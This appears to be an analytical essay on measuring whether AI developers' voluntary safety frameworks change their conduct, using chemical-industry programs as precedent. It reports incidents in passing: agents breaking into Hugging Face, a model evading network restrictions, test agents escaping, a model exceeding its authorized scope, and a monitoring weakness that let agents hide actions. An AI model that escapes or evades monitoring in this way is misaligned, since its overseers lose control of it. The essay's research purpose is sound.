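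A small sample also makes it hard to estimate how large an effect is. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, the 95 percent interval extended about 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of firms, so a similar study of 15 developers would have an interval of about

**±7 points × √(1,523 ÷ 15) ≈ ±70 points**

Their study measured pollution on a logarithmic scale, where ±0.7 ranges from a halving to a doubling. Researchers would need nearly 190 developers to narrow the interval to ±20 points.

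This calculation assumes that AI developers act independently and differ from one another as much as chemical firms do. It also assumes the same amount of data on each firm, an equally good correction for who joins, and the same share of members. The last assumption makes the result too pessimistic, because it would leave only one or two members among the 15 developers. If 12 of the 15 had adopted, a simple comparison of averages would give about ±50 points. The assumptions about data and independence are too optimistic, because the chemical data covered twelve years while the oldest AI framework is three years old, and AI developers watch one another closely.

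### Looking for an instrument

An instrument would have to affect safety practices only through adoption of a framework. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used membership of the chemical trade association before Responsible Care existed as one of their instruments. The nearest equivalent is membership of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. But chemical firms had joined their association largely for lobbying and other services, while the Forum's founders created it to work on AI safety, so membership could improve a developer's practices directly. Membership is also a poor predictor of adoption, since eight developers besides the founders have published frameworks.

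Pressure on a parent company's other businesses is more promising. A company facing an antitrust case over its search engine or online store may publish an AI framework to please governments, and the case would not necessarily change how its AI researchers test their models. This might work for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no separate parent business. Even at the first four companies, AI researchers share lawyers, directors and budgets with the rest of the company, so an antitrust case could make them more cautious without a framework.

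Another candidate is the location of a summit. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit, and Naver, a Korean internet company, published its framework less than a month later. Governments chose Seoul for reasons other than Naver's safety practices. However, a summit also brings public attention and perhaps new rules, and either could affect those practices directly. Hosting also doesn't reliably lead to adoption. France hosted the next summit, and the French developer Mistral AI is still not among the adopters.

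SB-53's revenue cutoff may be the best candidate. Two companies that train equally large models should be similar if one earns $490 million a year and the other $510 million, but only the second has to publish a framework. Some of the law's other requirements, such as transparency reports and whistleblower protection, apply to both, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Researchers would need several companies near the cutoff that had no framework before the law, and there may not be any. Ohio's Tox-Minus program also had too few plants near a cutoff for this approach to work. Even with enough companies, the study would estimate the effect of a legally binding framework, not a voluntary one.

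### Using the dates of adoption

Late adopters can serve as a comparison group for early ones. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had no framework for more than sixteen months after Anthropic published its own. Researchers could compare how Anthropic and these four companies changed over that period.

Comparing early and late adopters works only if the late adopters had not already begun to change. That is doubtful after the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, because a company with that deadline may start building its tests months earlier. If researchers use only data from before the summit, they have about eight months on Anthropic's framework, five on OpenAI's and a few days on Google DeepMind's. Each company released only a few major models in that time.

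*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) illustrates the problem with a study of programmers at one company. A company-wide mandate led many of them to start using AI tools, but at different times. The researchers could therefore compare each programmer's output before and after starting, and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They did not try to estimate a separate effect of the mandate. In their simulation, the jump in output was clear when they lined up programmers by their own start dates, but not when they used the date of the mandate.

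The Seoul deadline resembles the mandate. Researchers could estimate the effect better if they knew when each developer actually began a practice, such as testing whether its models could help build biological weapons. Developers rarely publish those dates. They also choose when to start. A new model may have alarmed them, and they could respond by improving safety in other ways too.

### When a developer weakens a commitment

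In a reverse test, researchers check what happens after a developer weakens or drops a commitment. If the commitment was the reason for a practice, the practice should become less common. There are many cases to study. In twelve revisions by seven developers, Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The revisions took place between October 2024 and July 2026, so their dates vary more than adoption dates do.

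For example, xAI's December 2025 framework allowed the company to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. The June 2026 version replaced this limit with a general requirement that risks be acceptable. Outsiders can run MASK on models from before and after the change, so they don't have to rely on xAI's own reports.

Suppose xAI's later models were dishonest more than half the time. The old limit might have been keeping dishonesty down, but xAI might also have dropped the limit because it expected its next model to fail. If dishonesty stayed low instead, the limit might never have mattered, or xAI might have kept using training methods it developed to meet the limit, much as treatment units outlasted the 33/50 program.

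The test is more convincing when a company has an outside reason for the change. In February 2026 Microsoft cut its scheduled discussions of how to improve its framework from two a year to one, explaining that it was adjusting to regulatory obligations. If it then held only one a year, the earlier commitment was probably the reason it had held two. But Microsoft might keep an easy promise to hold meetings and still break a costly one to delay a product.

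Laws can also hide the effect of dropping a commitment. If a developer drops a commitment to a practice that SB-53 or the European Union's code of practice also requires, it may continue the practice for legal reasons. Researchers would then need to study commitments that go beyond the law.

### Many decisions within one developer

Researchers can get more observations by studying many decisions at a single company. Vidovic and Khanna did something similar for 33/50 by comparing plants owned by the same companies. For AI, researchers could compare commitments, models or stages in a model's development.

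Going by Zhu's figures, about 230 commitments went through the twelve revisions without a material change, roughly as many as developers weakened. Researchers could check whether practices lapsed more often when a developer had weakened the commitment behind them than when it had left the commitment unchanged. This comparison would cancel out anything that affected all of a company's practices equally, such as a new chief executive. But developers may choose to weaken the commitments they were already struggling to keep. Outsiders also cannot observe many of the practices, especially those concerning security.

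Researchers can also compare models on either side of a framework's threshold. Capabilities increase gradually, but the required safeguards increase sharply once a model crosses the threshold. If a developer had dozens of models close to a threshold, and those just above it had much stronger safeguards than those just below, the threshold probably caused the difference.

In practice, there are too few models for this. OpenAI first gave a model its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, in September 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to selected customers of its program for authorized security work. On the same day it offered GPT-5.6 Cyber, an older model with the lower rating of High, to all of the program's customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

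The ratings may have caused this difference in access, but GPT-6 Cyber was also the newer model, and OpenAI planned to offer it to all approved customers within weeks, so this may have been an ordinary gradual release. OpenAI also rates its own models, so managers who want to avoid the stronger safeguards can argue for a lower rating. If they do, models just above and below the threshold would differ in more than their capabilities.

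Studying stages yields several decisions per model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release. But decisions made in the same period often resemble one another, because the same managers make them under the same competitive pressure. If ρ is the average correlation between n such decisions, they contain as much information as this number of independent ones:

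**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Suppose researchers compare 20 decisions made before a framework changed with 20 made after, and decisions in the same period have a correlation of 0.3. Each group of 20 then provides only about as much information as three independent decisions (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3).

A developer could produce better evidence by choosing at random which of its routine releases receive an additional outside review. Leaving the most dangerous models without that review at random would be reckless, so the results might not apply to them. Any study within one company also misses effects common to all of that company's decisions. If publishing a framework made OpenAI's whole staff more careful, comparing two OpenAI models would not reveal it.

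### Predictions made before a framework changes

Researchers can publish their predictions before a developer changes its framework. They could have done this in August 2026, when OpenAI was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Before seeing the company's next decisions, they could have listed which ones they would examine and what they expected to find if the new rules mattered. This would have prevented them from choosing the most striking results afterwards. Even if a framework has no effect, researchers who test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant result.

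Researchers could also test whether a framework helps people predict what a company will do. Two groups of forecasters would receive the same information about a company's models and past behavior, but only one group would see the framework. Forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the group with the framework puts the chance that the company will restrict a new model at 80 percent, and the other group puts it at 50 percent. If the company restricts the model, the groups score 0.04 and 0.25. If the group with the framework does better over many decisions, the framework contains useful information about the company's behavior.

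A framework that only described what a company already intended to do would improve the forecasts just as much as one that changed the company's plans, so better forecasts would not show that a framework had an effect. Forecasters also need commitments definite enough to predict from. Stelling and colleagues found current frameworks so vague that it is difficult to predict companies' decisions or determine whether they have kept their commitments.

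Frameworks may also change because of events that affect companies' behavior directly. OpenAI rewrote its rules after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI would probably have become more careful even under its old framework, so correctly predicting this change would not show that the new rules caused it.

### Tracing the reasons for a single decision

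Researchers can also investigate why a company made a particular decision. OpenAI cited its framework as the reason Astra, the first model it rated Critical, needed stronger safeguards. But it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 because of an incident. A model in training had evaded network restrictions and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report of OpenAI's account by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

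A company's stated reasons are not enough to establish whether its framework changed its behavior. OpenAI might have strengthened Astra's safeguards without a framework, and its framework might have influenced how it responded to the September incident. Internal records could help settle this. If engineers had planned the safeguards before OpenAI rated the model, the rating probably did not cause them. If managers wanted an earlier release and colleagues used the framework to overrule them, the framework probably contributed to the delay. Researchers could also check whether the company took similar care with risks its framework did not cover.

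Outsiders rarely see such records, but some may now get closer to them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure workplace at OpenAI, discussions with employees and rules for publishing results. The assessors will mainly judge the safeguards, not investigate why OpenAI adopted them. METR would also have an interest in what such an investigation found, because it introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies that are considering one.

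Even with full access, researchers cannot estimate an average effect from case studies. Companies may also be more willing to open their records on decisions that make them look careful. Some effects may leave no records. If employees never propose a risky project because they know the framework would rule it out, researchers will have no decision to trace.

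## How far the findings apply to AI developers

There are too few AI developers, and their frameworks are too new, to provide much evidence about the frameworks' effects, so an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give to results from other industries. Several writers have compared AI with those industries, but they chose different precedents and used them for different purposes.

### Who draws the comparison, and to what end

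Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code* is a case study of Responsible Care written for people who design AI standards. It treats the program's record in the 1990s as a warning. Members rated themselves on a six-point scale, the association encouraged them to go at their own pace, and by the end of the decade it had let the program stagnate. Von Knebel adds that weak AI standards could create a false sense of security. But the association later strengthened its code, and von Knebel takes this as a reason to adopt AI standards soon, even if the first ones are too weak.

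In the case study, von Knebel also concludes that much of Responsible Care's benefit was indirect, through company culture and shared know-how. The evidence for this is thin. For two of the channels, new norms and firms copying one another, von Knebel cites King and Lenox, who suggested the program might work in these ways but found no sign that members improved faster than non-members.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, rather than from environmental programs. It makes five recommendations for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. Simpson, Ortega and Trager chose industries in which such bodies had been key to improving safety, which suits their aim of designing better initiatives but means their cases can't show how often voluntary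 initiatives succeed. In nuclear power, a regulator that could shut down plants also backed the industry's own inspectors.

Others see voluntary commitments mainly as a step towards law. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025) that airlines adopted safety practices through their associations, and that these practices later became the basis of federal rules. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and he doubts there will be as much time for AI. Similarly, the chemical industry's association added a security code to Responsible Care after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The code introduced vulnerability assessments, which the government later included in its antiterrorism rules for chemical plants.

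AI frameworks may already have influenced legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic's policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that lawmakers in California and New York then put into law. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss the benefit of such laws, because they can bind both groups. It is also hard to know whether the states would have passed similar laws anyway.

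### The conditions side by side

The table compares the two most studied environmental programs with AI frameworks as they stood in late 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | 33/50 | AI frameworks, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the standard | Trade association, one code for all | EPA set the national targets, each company its own pledge | Each developer |
| Outside checks | Optional, from the mid-1990s | Public TRI data | Reviewers whom developers choose |
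| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | None | Fines under California law, otherwise none |
| Threat of regulation | Strong after Bhopal | Air standards already on the way | Some state and EU laws, but a White House that favors self-policing |
| Number of firms | 130 to 160 members | About 1,300 | 12 |
| Reputation | Largely shared | More individual, because the TRI identified polluters | Partly shared |
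| Cost of compliance | Low for paperwork, high for equipment | Depended on the pledge | Low for reports, high for delays |

### Who writes the standard

An AI developer can change its framework whenever it likes, whereas no single member could change Responsible Care's code. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions had pledged to delay models that might be dangerous. Under the new version, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic's reasons were the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

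OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by the Greek site Liberal.gr. It promised to announce any adjustment and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also changes the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons from those in the previous report. In a second post on version 3.0, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", though he credits the company for admitting that it would not keep its earlier promises.

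All this suggests that frameworks will constrain developers less than Responsible Care constrained its members. However, a shared code has to be acceptable to its least willing signatory, and Responsible Care's contained no numerical targets for pollution. A developer that writes its own goals can make them more demanding. For example, Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for defeating its chemical and biological safeguards that would find as much as all the outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on October 6. The example shows that a developer's own goal can be specific, but not that the goal made Anthropic do more, because the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

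### Outside checks

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has gone further in keeping that promise. By October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish.

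OpenAI's first agreements with its four assessors, signed on November 16, are narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agree. They have a dispute with the company, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. By Mowshowitz's account, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the most important information for evaluating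 its framework.

Some of these reviews are more thorough than Responsible Care's audits. The chemical industry's auditors checked that a company had a working management system but did not try to defeat it. By contrast, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to METR. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The finding that certification did not reduce chemical pollution may therefore be a poor guide to what such tests can achieve.

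Other reviews are much more limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours of expert work, but could not properly test the final version.

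Auditor independence is a problem in both the chemical and AI industries. Von Knebel notes that Responsible Care's members chose their own auditors, which weakened the program's credibility. AI developers also choose their own auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group.

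### Penalties and the threat of regulation

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. *US AI accord* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, with no common auditor and no single testing method. The head of an audit firm has called this arrangement a giant loophole (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026), though her firm sells the kind of assessment that stricter rules would require.

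The accord adds outside auditors to what the companies had promised, but it may also weaken the threat of regulation, which made voluntary programs work better elsewhere. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that by September he favored what he called "self-policing". The accord may have reduced the pressure for a federal law, or the president may have signed it because he already opposed one.

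Voluntary programs can also reduce the scrutiny members get under existing law. Von Knebel quotes a study that found "strong evidence of regulatory relief" for Responsible Care's members, who had fewer planned inspections than other firms. AI developers could similarly get less scrutiny if officials come to rely on evaluators whom the developers chose.

Courts may penalize developers where lawmakers do not. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so Wildeford argues that once a voluntary practice becomes common, a developer that neglects it risks losing a lawsuit. The same risk gives developers a reason to promise less. Similarly, fear of the courts was one reason some Canadian chemical companies hesitated over their association's first statement of policy.

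California law now requires some of what was voluntary for AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The environmental results apply most directly to commitments that go beyond such laws, because companies faced no legal penalty for breaking promises made under Responsible Care or 33/50.

### Reputation, rivalry and cost

Chemical firms adopted a common code because the public judged them together. AI developers also share a reputation to some extent. In autumn 2026, after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Federal Trade Commission investigated the whole industry. But users know which company made their chatbot, so a careful developer can win customers from a careless one. This reduces the need for a common code but gives each company more reason to look careful.

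With so few developers, each can watch the others closely. The chemical association tried to enroll everyone, but Von Knebel suggests concentrating on the few most influential companies. But each developer's behavior also matters more when there are few of them. A chemical company could not excuse itself from Responsible Care's code by pointing to a competitor that polluted, whereas the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks could let both companies loosen their limits after one careless release by another developer.

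Compliance can also be expensive. OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research from stricter security. In the chemical industry, an association representative told the Senate that members had spent more than $17 billion under the security code. That spending partly protected the companies' own plants, whereas a developer that holds back a model loses revenue to protect mostly outsiders.

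### Why a pause after an incident is weak evidence

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The next month it described the pause as acting on its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not make a system safe enough. On its face, the framework worked as intended.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early tests suggested its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A company without a framework would have had good reasons to stop after a break-in too, including lawsuits, angry customers and the chance of another attack. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, so the framework alone can't explain everything it did.

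Some invented figures show how little such a pause reveals. Suppose an evaluator considers it equally likely that a framework influences a developer's decisions to pause and that it does not. After a serious break-in, the developer would pause with a probability of 95 percent if the framework matters and 85 percent if it doesn't. Seeing a pause should then raise the evaluator's confidence that the framework matters from 50 percent to

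**0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%**

A pause after a worrying test result, when no incident had occurred, would be much stronger evidence. If the two probabilities were 60 and 10 percent in that case, the evaluator's confidence would rise to about 86 percent.

OpenAI's statement contains one example closer to this. On August 7, when the company determined that Astra might have Critical capabilities, it began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools, not only during training and evaluation. A threshold in the framework triggered that rule. But the break-in had happened only weeks earlier and may have made managers apply the threshold more strictly.

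The later pauses are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September also followed an incident, and the company resumed training only after fixing flaws that its own test agents had used to escape (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). According to a September 2026 Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Those tests might have stopped the release even without a framework.

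Anthropic's case is the most puzzling. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so the original pledge was evidently not necessary for the pause, though the newer policy may have contributed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, stated on November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of the newer policy, but this second-hand account does not establish a connection with the pause.

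### The case for and against applying the findings

The main argument for applying the findings to AI developers is that the reasons Responsible Care failed to cut pollution have little to do with chemicals. Members graded themselves, outsiders couldn't see how hard they tried, and a firm could save money by being less careful. AI developers face the same temptation under more competitive pressure. Wildeford compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off being careful but each company gains by cutting corners. The chemical industry's common code did not overcome this temptation, and a framework that the developer can rewrite seems even less likely to.

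However, AI frameworks mainly aim to prevent disasters, and the evidence on chemical accidents was more favorable than the evidence on pollution. A disaster would also hurt the developer responsible for it. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can leave a company they consider reckless. This gives managers a reason to keep their promises, and chemical firms may have felt less of this pressure. A few reviewers of AI developers now have deeper access than Responsible Care's auditors had.

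The accident results are more relevant to failures like the Hugging Face break-in than to the catastrophes that frameworks are chiefly meant to prevent. Chemical plants have accidents often enough for managers to learn from them. Wildeford notes that a dam collapse in 1911, which killed 78 people, led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but that a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

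Neither argument is conclusive for frameworks as a whole, because a framework contains many different commitments. Responsible Care seemed to help where improvement was cheap and failure was costly for the firm, but not where members had to buy equipment that mostly benefited others. By that reasoning, frameworks should have more effect on testing and on security against theft, which protects the developer itself, than on decisions to hold back a profitable model.

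### Using the precedent as a prior

An evaluator can make a judgment about relevance explicit by turning it into a prior, a probability distribution for the effect before seeing any AI data. Suppose a study estimates that frameworks reduce serious safety incidents by 30 percent, with a standard error of 35 points. If the prior and the estimate both follow bell curves, and the prior centers on zero, the combined estimate is

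**30% × prior SD² ÷ (prior SD² + 35²)**

Positive numbers are reductions in incidents. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the true effect might lie from the center of the prior. An evaluator who thinks AI frameworks closely resemble voluntary programs with no effect might choose an SD of 10 points, which puts a 95 percent probability on an effect between about −20 and +20 percent. One who considers those programs only loosely relevant might choose 40 points. The last row is for an evaluator who expects frameworks to work about as well as a fairly successful program, so the prior centers on a 20 percent reduction.

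| Prior | Combined estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, AI data only | 30% | −39% to +99% |
| Center 0, SD 10 | 2% | −17% to +21% |
| Center 0, SD 40 | 17% | −35% to +69% |
| Center 20%, SD 20 | 22% | −12% to +56% |

The AI data are the same in every row, so the evaluator's conclusion depends on how relevant the environmental findings are judged to be to AI developers. With an SD of 10, the study gets a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 1,225), or about 8 percent, and the evaluator concludes that frameworks do almost nothing. With an SD of 40, its weight is 57 percent and the evaluator expects a worthwhile benefit.

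The study can't settle which judgment is right. An evaluator who gives equal credence to the two priors centered on zero should favor the narrow one by only 55 to 45 after seeing the estimate. Averaging the two results with those weights gives a reduction of about 9 percent.

A standard deviation of 10 looks too small, because estimates in the environmental studies range from a 16 percent increase in pollution under Responsible Care to a 25 percent cut under 33/50 and even larger reductions in accidents. But part of that spread comes from chance and uncorrected bias, so the true effects probably vary less than the published estimates.

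The choice of prior would matter much less if the AI evidence were more precise. With a standard error of 5 points instead of 35, the two priors centered on zero would give 24 and 30 percent. Reaching that precision would take thousands of developers, based on the earlier calculation for a small industry.
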